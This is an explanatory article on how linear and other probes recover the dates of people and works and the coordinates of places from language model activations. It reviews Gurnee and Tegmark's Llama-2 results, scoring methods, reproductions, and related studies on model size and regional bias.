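# Linear probes for the dates of events and locations of places in language models

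## What does a linear probe read from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. For each piece of text it processes, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to make its prediction. A linear probe is a linear regression that researchers fit to these activations, separately from the model, to predict a label. The label may be a part of speech, a sentiment, the year a person died, the year a song came out, or the latitude and longitude of a town.

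Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They fitted a linear classifier to the features at each layer of a network, keeping its parameters separate so that the probe did not affect the network's training. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, drew attention to probes for dates and places. They fitted linear regression probes to Llama-2, a family of Meta models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and recovered dates and coordinates for most of their datasets with fair accuracy. They took this as evidence that the models have basic ingredients of a "world model", an internal representation of the world that text describes. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what such a regression detects, and therefore on the steps from a name to a predicted year.

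### From a name to a list of numbers

Gurnee and Tegmark's data include 37,539 historical figures, such as Dante Alighieri. Before a model can process a name, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reanalysed the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's data and found that 97% of the names take up more than one token in Pythia, a family of open research models, and that the median is three tokens.

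The model replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, which has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. A stack of layers then updates the list. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's list on its own. Both add their result to what is already there. Leaving out some normalization steps, the list for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

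$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it, and whatever one layer has added stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The activations in date and place probing are snapshots of this stream: one list, for one token, after one layer.

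Researchers usually take the activations at the last token of a name, where the model has processed the whole name. Models such as Llama-2 work from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "Dante" are therefore the same whether "Alighieri" (died 1321) or "Gabriel Rossetti" (died 1882) comes next, and a probe at that token would give both men the same date.

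Geva and colleagues found that information about a person or thing collects at the last token of its name. They tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 factual statements each that the model completed correctly. They converted the activation at a given token into a ranking of the model's vocabulary and counted how many of the top fifty entries appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the models add most of this information during processing. The early MLP layers are its main source. For "Roman Republic", the high-ranking entries in GPT-2 included "Augustus", "circa" and "Caesar". However, the measure counts associated words, so a high share doesn't mean that the list includes anything like a date.

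### Fitting the regression

To build a probe, researchers run every name through the model, alone or after a short prompt, and save the activation at the last token for a chosen layer. With $n$ names and $d$ numbers per activation, this gives a table $A$ of $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The true death years, or the latitudes and longitudes, go into a second table $Y$. Gurnee and Tegmark then compute the weights $\hat{W}$ of a ridge regression:

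$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}Y$$

The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second is a penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a number $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. A probe on the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 weights for each quantity it predicts, enough to fit chance patterns in the training names, such as an activation entry that happens to be high for a few obscure popes. A large weight lowers the sum of the two terms only if it reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary least squares, and as $\lambda$ grows all weights shrink towards zero.

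Gurnee and Tegmark choose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they predict the date or location of each training name from a fit to all the others, and they keep the value that predicts best. An algebraic shortcut avoids thousands of separate fits. They do not use the test names to choose $\lambda$.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and the table lists them for four people with known death years. The last row is for a new person whose death year the probe has to predict.

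| Activation | True year of death | Predicted, λ = 0 | Predicted, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1600 | 1600 | 1623 |
| (2, 1) | 1700 | 1700 | 1714 |
| (3, 0) | 1800 | 1800 | 1786 |
| (4, 1) | 1900 | 1900 | 1877 |
| (2.5, 1) | unknown | 1750 | 1755 |

Without a penalty, the rule fits the data exactly. It predicts the year as 1500 plus 100 times the first entry and gives the second entry no weight. The new person's predicted year of death is 1500 + 250 = 1750. With $\lambda = 1$, the rule becomes roughly 1541 plus 82 times the first entry plus 9 times the second. All four training predictions move towards the average year, 1750, and a little weight shifts to the second entry because it tends to rise with the first. The penalty only makes the fit worse here because the data contain no noise. With thousands of entries, many of them irrelevant to dates, a rule trained without the penalty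 would fit noise in the data.

The constant 1500 is the intercept. The formula above leaves it out, but the toy case needs it. Without an intercept, the best rule is 600 times the first entry, which would put the four deaths in the years 600, 1200, 1800 and 2400. Barenholtz's probes include an intercept.

There are two reasons to use a linear probe rather than a more flexible one. First, the model's own layers take their input from the residual stream through linear maps, so a linear probe has access to it in much the same way as the rest of the network. Second, linear probes seem less prone to memorizing labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews work in which Hewitt and Liang assigned labels at random, so that a probe could predict them only by memorizing them. Linear probes tended to score much higher on the real labels than on the random ones, while the gap for nonlinear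 probes tended to be small. Still, Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a linear probe with thousands of weights can memorize a good deal.

### Scoring the predictions

The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for. It equals one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean. For example, if three people died in 1650, 1750 and 1850, and a probe predicts 1660, 1730 and 1850, the errors are 10, 20 and 0 years, and their squares add up to 500. The true years are 100, 0 and 100 years from their mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 20,000. R² is 1 − 500/20,000 = 0.975. A probe that predicted 1750 every time would score 0, and one that swapped the first and last dates would score −3.

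R² depends on the spread of the true dates as well as the size of the errors. If the three people had died in 1745, 1750 and 1755, errors of the same size would give an R² of −9. When the dates span millennia, R² can be high even if the errors are large. Barenholtz's probe for year of death on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 reaches an R² of 0.78 with a median error of 95 years, over a span of nearly 2,800 years.

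Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. It is 1 when the predictions are in the right order and −1 when they are in reverse order. Predictions of 1700, 1705 and 1710 for the three deaths in 1650, 1750 and 1850 have a perfect rank correlation but an R² of about −0.21. A rank correlation far above R² is a sign that a probe has the order right but the scale or starting point wrong. For places, Gurnee and Tegmark average the correlations for latitude and longitude.

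Distance in kilometres is a poor measure of a probe's error because places are unevenly spread. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that an error of 500 km is far more serious for a city on the East Coast of the United States, where it can move the city past several others, than for one in Siberia, where the nearest city may be more than 500 km away. They therefore also compute a proximity error for each entity, which is the share of all entities whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. If a test set has 1,000 places and the predicted positions of 70 others are closer to the real Boston than Boston's own, Boston's proximity error is 0.07. The best possible score is 0, and random guessing would give 0.5 on average. Proximity error can be computed for years in the same way.

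This measure accounts for the density of places in the dataset, which differs from the density of towns on Earth. Gurnee and Tegmark took their places from English Wikipedia and noticed that it included many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A British station that the probe misplaces is therefore compared with many others nearby.

These scores are meaningful only in comparison with what simpler inputs achieve. Belinkov gives the example of an imaginary probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on that comparison. For dates and places, the most important simpler input is the static word embedding, a fixed list of numbers for each word. An algorithm learns these lists from the words that occur near each word in a large body of text, so words with similar neighbours have similar lists. A word has the same list in every context ("sharp"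 has the same list in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit"), and a name of several words gets the average of their lists. Researchers can fit the same ridge regression to these averages to see how much of the score they can get without a language model.

### Decodable, represented, used

If a linear probe on one layer predicts death years well for people outside its training data, the year is linearly decodable from that layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature, dataset and tolerance for error. Changing any of these may reverse the result. They cite Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified discs as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from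 the point of view of the player to move. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the year as a position in time. This would mean that the activations arrange people along something like a timeline, with Dante nearer to Petrarch (died 1374) than to Rossetti. The activations could instead carry unordered, equally distant tags such as "medieval" and "Florentine". A regression could still make a decent estimate of the year by learning an average year for each tag, but the order of the years would then come from the researcher's labels.

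Machine learning has a loose sense of "representation" in which any internal state of a network counts as one, as Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding's own criteria, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science, are stricter. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. For example, if the activation for Dante put his death in 1421 instead of 1321, the rest of the model should treat him as a man of the fifteenth century. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also requires more than information. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory, but it does not represent the ink for someone who navigates by it, because nothing that person does with the map depends on that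 information.

Harding and Yetman thus treat use as part of representation. Experiments test how activations arrange people separately from whether the model relies on that arrangement. Saying that the model uses the year means that its output depends on the year, which a probe alone cannot establish, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves note. One reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. This can easily happen because each layer's contribution stays in the residual stream by default.

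The appropriate way to test whether the model uses the date a probe reads is to change Dante's activation so that the probe's estimate moves from 1321 to 1421, run the remaining layers, and check whether the model's answers about him shift accordingly. Earlier work on other properties gives mixed evidence about whether models use what probes can read. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which a linguistic property was the same in every example and so didn't help with the task. Probes could sometimes still recover the property from the resulting model. But Belinkov also cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that the more easily a probe could extract a property, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it.

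## How accurately were dates and coordinates recovered from Llama-2?

In an October 2023 paper, Gurnee and Tegmark tested linear probes on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On names they had not been trained on, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world and about 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death. For places inside New York City, the best R² was only 0.36. The Llama-2 models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well a probe would do on a current model.

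### Six datasets of names and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dated people, works and events, with about 187,000 entries in total.

| Dataset | Entries | What the probe predicts | Main filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views, 2018–2020 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. |
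| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | the city's own list of points of interest |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | the 350 most famous deaths per decade |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views, 2018–2020 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | *New York Times*, early pages, five news desks |

The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The threshold of 5,000 views, or between four and five a day, is a rough test of whether a language model is likely to know the place.

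For the United States, Gurnee and Tegmark added colleges, counties, cities and zip codes. Many American places share a name (there are 31 Washington Counties), so they removed duplicates unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest. They also dropped cities with fewer than 500 people. The New York list includes schools, places of worship, transit stops, bridges and public housing, most of them far more obscure than anything in the other datasets.

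The historical figures are a selection of at most 350 per decade from a catalogue of 1.22 million people. Gurnee and Tegmark measured fame by a person's entry number in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, which they call an imperfect measure. The cap has a large effect on the spread of dates. Most decades from the twelfth century on come close to it, but few recorded deaths from antiquity were available. When Barenholtz cut the figures into five groups of nearly equal size, the earliest group ran from 935 BC to AD 1150, while each of the others covered only 207 to 235 years. A probe can therefore do well on this dataset mostly by dating people from the last nine centuries.

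The headlines date from 2010 to 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark wanted headlines about events that a reader could place in time, so they kept only those from the first ten pages of the print edition and from the foreign, national, politics, Washington and obituary desks. They also removed every headline with a question mark.

The test entries for the world places are a random 20% of the dataset, a split that *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) later reused. A random split can leak information if a test entry is nearly the same as a training entry. For example, the New York City list includes many New York University buildings, and a probe that learned the position of one could place the others without any information about the city. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore put all locations in the same complex on the same side of the split. They did the same for all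 the works of one musician, director or author, so that a probe could not date one Queen song after training on another.

These precautions stop the probe from memorizing test answers, but a name can still contain clues to its date or location. About a quarter of the world places had a state or province at the end, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token, where they read the activation, would not be the name of a state. But attention can still carry information from "Iowa" forward to "County", so a model that encodes only where Iowa is can still give a fair location for the county. Similarly, the names of songs, films and books include the creator ("Stephen King's It") because many titles are generic. A model that associates Queen with the 1970s and 1980s can give a fair date for "Bohemian Rhapsody" without any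 information about the song itself.

### Accuracy by dataset and model size

Gurnee and Tegmark compared the models at 60% of their depth, which is layer 19 of 32 in the smallest model and layer 48 of 80 in the largest. The table gives the R² of the linear probes on the test entries. For places, this is the average of the R² values for latitude and longitude.

| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B | Error left at 70B, as a share of the standard deviation |
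|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 30% |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 37% |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 80% |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 41% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 34% |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 50% |

The last column is the square root of 1 − R², which gives the root-mean-square error as a share of the standard deviation. This measure gives large misses extra weight. For the world places on the 70B model, the error is √0.089, or about 30%, compared with 100% for a probe that always predicted the average place. An R² of 0.75 only halves the error, so R² can make a probe look more accurate than this column does. The R² of 0.78 for years of death on the smallest model corresponds to an error of 47%.

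The probes' accuracy on songs, films and books can be converted into a rough error in years. These works date from 1950 to 2020, and if they were spread evenly over that period, the standard deviation of their dates would be about 20 years. The typical error would then be about seven years for the 70B model and nine for the 7B model. By the same reasoning, the 70B model's probe would typically be off by about a year and a half for headlines, which span only eleven years.

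Accuracy rises with model size on all six datasets, and it rises more where the 7B model does badly than where it does well. From the smallest model to the largest, R² rises by 0.03 for the world places, 0.14 for New York and 0.18 for headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected low scores for New York because its places are obscure. They take the jump at 70 billion parameters as a sign that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. They are extrapolating from one model, whose probe still had 80% of the error of always guessing the average location.

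Gurnee and Tegmark mapped the 70B model's world and US results by plotting each test place at the position that a probe predicted from layer 50 and colouring it by its true continent or state. The continents appear roughly in their places on the world map, and the states roughly in theirs on the US map. The test places were not in the probes' training data, but other places in the same countries and states were. The probes placed regions much less accurately when the researchers left a whole country or state out of the training data.

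### The rise through the layers

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe to every layer. On all their datasets, accuracy rose smoothly over roughly the first half of the layers and then leveled off. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B with a different kind of probe and a new split of the US places and of the songs, films and books.

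Their probes start at layer 1, after the model has done some processing. Barenholtz added layer 0, the embedding of the name's last token before any attention. On Llama-2-7B, a probe on this embedding reaches an R² of 0.49 for latitude, 0.56 for longitude and 0.31 for year of death. At layer 24, which Barenholtz chose on a validation set, the scores are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78. The layer 0 scores for places are more than half those at layer 24, partly because endings such as "-shire" or "-grad" are common in some regions and rare in others.

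Some of the rise could come from the model combining the pieces of a name. To check this, Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of all tokens in each name, which gives a probe every piece but none of the layers' processing. The R² was 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. Combining the pieces accounts for a good part of the gain for people but little of the gain for places. Most of the rest must come from the layers' processing.

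Gurnee and Tegmark expect that the same parts of the model build up dates and positions and recall facts about a subject. The timing fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early MLP layers add most of the information about a subject at its last token. The plateau is harder to interpret because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have added, so accuracy could remain high in the second half of the layers even if no later layer used the information.

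Gurnee and Tegmark also probed the Pythia models, which gave much less accurate results than Llama-2. They suspect the cause is the amount of training text, which was about two trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia, and they report the rest of their results for Llama-2 only. On the test names, Barenholtz measured an R² of 0.74 for places and 0.70 for year of death with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 with Llama-2-7B. But these two models differ in size as well as in training text, and Barenholtz notes that such comparisons cannot separate the effects of data, architecture and the number of entries in an activation.

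### Linear and nonlinear probes

A high R² from a linear probe shows that a linear rule works well, but not whether a more flexible rule would work much better. For example, if a model placed the years from 1950 to 2020 around a circle, with 1950 next to 2020, no single direction in the activations would put the years in order. A linear probe would then do poorly, even though a small neural network could learn to follow the circle and do well.

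Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained small networks on the same activations. Each network computes 256 weighted sums of the activation's entries, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the results into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 \, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the activation, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the weights $W_1$, $W_2$ and constants $b_1$, $b_2$ are learned in training. The networks did only slightly better than the linear probes at best. They raised R² by about 0.02 for each model on the world places, and by no more than that on any other dataset. In several cases R² fell. On Llama-2-7B, for example, it dropped from 0.79 to 0.75 for songs, films and books, and from 0.56 to 0.47 for headlines.

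Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that this is strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, though they add that it may show only that space and time are linearly decodable. The test is somewhat weaker than it looks because the networks can overfit. For the 7B model, $W_1$ alone has more than a million weights, while the training part of the headlines has fewer than 23,000 entries. A network that scores below a linear probe has probably overfitted, so its score doesn't show how much nonlinear information the activations hold. The world places give better evidence, because the networks had more than 30,000 training entries and did only very slightly better than the linear probes.

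Modell's method searches for the probe's target as well as fitting the probe, whereas an ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. Among all reasonably smooth functions of the year, it finds the one that a linear probe can predict most accurately, then the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. If the activations of Llama-2-7B arranged works by a distorted version of time, such as one that stretched the 1960s and squeezed the 1990s, the method would find that version, and a linear probe would predict it more accurately than the plain year.

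For 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, the function of release date that a linear probe could predict best was almost exactly the year itself, at every layer. For 17,381 places in the US, three functions of location were much easier to predict than the rest, and the best of them had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. Latitude and longitude are thus convenient targets, but not the easiest to predict. Many of the functions that Modell found pick out individual states once they are rotated into a more interpretable form. Gurnee and Tegmark examined how far a probe's map consists of such regions by reducing the activations to fewer dimensions and by testing probes on types of place they had not been trained on.

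### Changing the text before the name

In most of these tests, the only thing before the name was a marker for the start of the text. Gurnee and Tegmark then tried putting a question before the name, because a model might retrieve a location only when the context calls for it. The questions asked for things like a place's latitude and longitude or a book's release date. For places in the United States and New York, some questions also mentioned the country or the city, to help distinguish places with common names like "City Hall".

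Putting a question before the name had almost no effect on the results. Words after a name cannot change the activation at the name, so in the question "Where is X in the world?", used in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, only "Where is" can affect the probe's input. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that this results from training. Many different continuations can follow a name, so it helps the model to compute information at the name that is useful for many of them. If so, dates and positions are part of the default processing of a name.

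Two other changes did lower accuracy. Putting ten random tokens in front of each name, with a different set for each one, hurt accuracy more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. Writing the names in capital letters did less damage. Capital letters change how the tokenizer splits a name, so the model has to recognize Dante Alighieri from unfamiliar pieces. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their results as robust to prompting in the abstract and as "fairly robust" in the discussion, and the more cautious wording fits the random-token result better. But random tokens are an unnatural context, and the experiment doesn't show what happens to a name in the middle of an ordinary paragraph.

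The only change Gurnee and Tegmark made that clearly improved accuracy was adding a full stop to headlines and reading the activation there instead of at the last word. They suggest that models use the full stop to store a summary of the sentence before it. This would explain why headlines benefit in particular. The last token of a name such as "Dante Alighieri" is a natural place to store its date, but a headline's date depends on a combination of people, places and events, and its last word may be unrelated to most of them. The low scores for headlines in the table may therefore partly reflect where the probe read the activation.

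### Errors in kilometres and years

Barenholtz repeated the probes for world places and historical figures on Llama-2-7B, using the same data and split into training and test names. The R² was 0.87 for places and 0.78 for year of death, compared with the published 0.88 and 0.79. The original accuracy therefore does not depend on one group's code. The reproduction covers only the smallest of the three Llama-2 models and two of the six datasets. It mainly adds error figures in units that are easier to judge.

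The median error for year of death was 95 years across 7,316 test figures, nearly the whole test set. For Dante, who died in 1321, an error of that size would put his death in 1226 or 1416. The probe can usually tell a medieval poet from a Victorian one, but it often can't distinguish medieval poets who lived a generation apart.

For places, half of the predictions were within 758 km of the true location, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. Barenholtz reports this figure only for the 5,984 places, about three quarters of the test set, that also have a static entity vector. This is a fixed list of numbers for a Wikipedia article, learned from the text around links to it. He needed the vectors for a comparison with the language models, but the places that have them are easier to locate. A Llama-2 probe trained on all the training places had an R² of about 0.90 on test places with a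 vector and about 0.70 on the 695 without one, so the median error for all the test places must be somewhat higher than 758 km.

In a second set of results, from repeated random splits of a larger group of places, the median error was about 3 degrees of latitude and 8 degrees of longitude. Three degrees of latitude are about 330 km anywhere on Earth. Eight degrees of longitude are about 890 km at the equator and about 570 km at the latitude of Frankfurt. The probe is less precise from east to west than from north to south, even though R² is 0.89 for both. Longitude has a much wider range than latitude, so the same R² allows a larger error.

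Historical figures with an entity vector are also easier to date. The median error for the 4,707 of them in the test set is 84 years, and the R² is 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the other figures. Barenholtz points out that part of this gap arises because the death years of figures without a vector are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 396 years against 482. Converting R² back into years gives a typical error of about 205 years for figures with a vector and about 224 for those without, a much smaller difference than the R² values suggest.

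The same calculation shows that the errors are uneven. For the figures with an entity vector, the root-mean-square error is about 205 years, more than twice the median of 84. If the errors followed a bell curve, the median would be about two thirds of the root mean square, or 138 years. The probe must therefore be off by less than that for most people and by several centuries for a minority.

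## Do other models and other methods find the same thing?

Several groups have recovered dates and positions from models other than Llama-2 and with methods other than ridge regression. Their results broadly agree with Gurnee and Tegmark's, but most of these studies measure something slightly different, such as the model's own answer, a ranking, or the distance between two years. There seem to be no published results for the frontier models of 2026.

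### Predicting the model's own answer

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. For each of six numeric properties, they sampled 1,000 popular people or places from Wikidata. They put each name into a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and saved the activation at the last token of the name, from a layer about 30% of the way through the model.

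Heinzerling and Inui trained their probe to predict the model's own answer, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark used the true value. Suppose a model answers that Popper was born in 1912, ten years too late. A probe that predicts 1912 from the activation is ten years off if the label is the true year, but exactly right if the label is the model's answer. A probe for true years can fail because the model lacks the date or because the date is not linearly decodable. Using the model's answers as labels mostly avoids the first problem, but it also means that the probe's R² doesn't measure how accurate the model's dates are.

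They fitted the probes with partial least squares (PLS), a regression that first finds the few directions in the activations that vary most with the label. With the averages subtracted from the activations $A$ and the labels $y$, the first direction is

$$w = \frac{A^{T}y}{\|A^{T}y\|}$$

so each entry gets a weight proportional to its covariance with the label. In the toy table used earlier for ridge regression, the covariance of the first entry with the year is five times that of the second, so PLS combines them in the ratio 5 to 1. This gives sums of 5, 11, 15 and 21, and a regression on these sums predicts 1597, 1712, 1788 and 1903 for the deaths in 1600, 1700, 1800 and 1900. PLS then looks for a second direction in what is left of the activations, and with both directions the fit is exact.

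The table shows the best R² for each property and model.

| Property | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death year | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Latitude | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Longitude | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Population | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Elevation | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

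On Llama 2 13B, every property except elevation reaches at least 0.79. Elevation scores low on all four models, which shows that the method does not fit every numeric property well. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the labels or replaced the activations with random ones, PLS found no predictive directions.

They found that two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the best R², and two or three to reach 80%. The activations of Llama 2 13B have 5,120 entries. Heinzerling and Inui reported needing 50 to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions in which the activations for the names differ most and ignores the labels. This gap suggests that dates and positions take up few directions, but not the ones in which activations vary most.

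Like a ridge probe, a fitted PLS model predicts a year from a single weighted sum of the activation's entries. The components are the steps by which PLS builds this sum, so six components do not mean that the language model stores a year as six numbers. Heinzerling and Inui add that activations may vary in far fewer dimensions than they have entries. Estimates of this number of dimensions for other models range from about 10 to 70. If it were 10 for Llama 2 7B, it would be no surprise that a ten-dimensional subspace holds all the information about latitude.

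El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, used PLS with five components on newer models, testing birth year, death year and latitude on Llama 3 8B, and only birth year on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. R² was above 0.8 in every case. They took the activations from names inside comparison questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", so the probes could still read the dates when the text also mentioned another person.

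However, they kept only people and places that the model had answered correctly. With the best prompt, Llama 3 gave the right birth year for 72% of the people and Qwen2.5 for 41%. The Qwen result therefore covers less than half of the original sample, and a probe for everyone's true birth year would probably do worse. Both groups also found that editing activations along these directions changed the models' answers.

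### Model size and regional bias

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* extends Gurnee and Tegmark's test on world places to many more models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot fitted ridge probes to six families of models that process text from left to right, including GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, and to several that process text in both directions, such as BERT. R² rose with size in every kind of model, and even very small models gave a recognizable world map. Size was not the only factor, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size. XLM-R, trained on many languages, did worse than comparable models, although its training text probably covered more of the world. An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), also found that larger models encoded more geography, but that the models of the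 time encoded little more than static word embeddings did.

Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. To test whether this explained the gain, Godey and his co-authors joined each activation to a copy of itself, doubling its length without adding information. The probes did slightly worse, and the authors concluded that length alone was not the cause. But this is weak evidence about the effect of length. If a ridge probe splits each weight equally between an entry and its copy, its predictions stay the same and its penalty is halved, since $2(w/2)^2 = w^2/2$. The doubled probe is thus the original probe with a weaker penalty. The extra entries in a larger model are not copies, so they do give the probe more freedom. A better test would shorten the larger model's activations to the length of the smaller model's.

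In Heinzerling and Inui's table, where the labels are the models' own answers, Llama 2 13B does slightly better than the 7B model on birth and death years and slightly worse on latitude and longitude. With these labels, size makes little difference, at least between these two models. Larger models may mainly have more accurate information about places, without arranging it any more linearly.

Godey and his co-authors also examined where the probes make errors. On the Pythia models, the average squared error fell on every continent as the models grew, but errors were still highest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. They measured how unevenly errors were spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has the same error and rises as the errors concentrate in a few countries. The coefficient increased with model size. This can happen even when every country's error falls.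 For example, if the errors for two countries drop from 10 and 20 to 4 and 12, the second country's error goes from twice the first's to three times.

They looked for causes in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. They counted country names because the names of smaller places can be ambiguous (Fully, for example, is a town in Switzerland). They found 15 million mentions in an extract of 3.5 million documents. Probes tended to have smaller errors for places in countries mentioned more often, although the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. A place's population did not correlate with the error.

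Part of the regional pattern could come from the probe. Ridge regression pulls predictions towards the average training place, which increases the error more for places at the edge of the map than for those near the middle. Oceania is at the edge in both latitude and longitude. This effect is hard to separate from a real lack of information about the region, and squared error in degrees does not do so.

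### A time axis from a few examples

Ridge and PLS probes need access to a model's activations and hundreds or thousands of labelled names. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs neither. It works with text embeddings from commercial OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI models. A text embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole text, and it is the only output customers see from these models.

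The method starts with a few pairs of texts whose order is known, called seeds. Feuerstein and colleagues subtract the embedding of the early text from that of the late one and add up these differences over the $K$ pairs:

$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - q_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the late text and $q_k$ the early one. They score every other text by the cosine similarity between its embedding and $d$, which is high when the text resembles the late seeds more than the early ones. They fit no regression, so the scores order the texts without assigning years. They evaluate this order with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

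They first applied the method to the State of the Union addresses that US presidents gave between 1988 and 2019. With three pairs of seeds, τ was 0.79 for a Voyage AI model and 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002. A τ of 0.79 means that about 90% of pairs of speeches were in the right order. For speeches by Republican presidents only, τ was 0.87 for the Voyage model and 0.72 for ada-002. For speeches by Democratic presidents only, it was 0.71 and 0.80. There are only about thirty speeches, and the seeds are the earliest and latest ones, so they raise τ if they count towards it.

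In a stricter test on news, Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the articles in a newspaper's World section for each day from May 2020 to October 2025. They chose seed days from the two ends of the period, at random but sorted into an early and a late group, or at random without sorting. The unsorted seeds are a control, which should give correlations near zero if the method measures time. The sorted random seeds did much better than the unsorted ones and, with enough seeds, better than the days at the two ends. The scores for the two-ends method exclude the seed days.

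For places, one study used Google's text-embedding-004 on the names of well-known sites, with two pairs of labelled places as seeds. The scores correlated with true position at 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude (τ was 0.62 and 0.80). Squaring these correlations gives 0.63 and 0.89, the R² of the best straight-line conversion from score to degrees on the same sites. That is a good result for four labelled places, but the sites are far more famous than most in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because the statue has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

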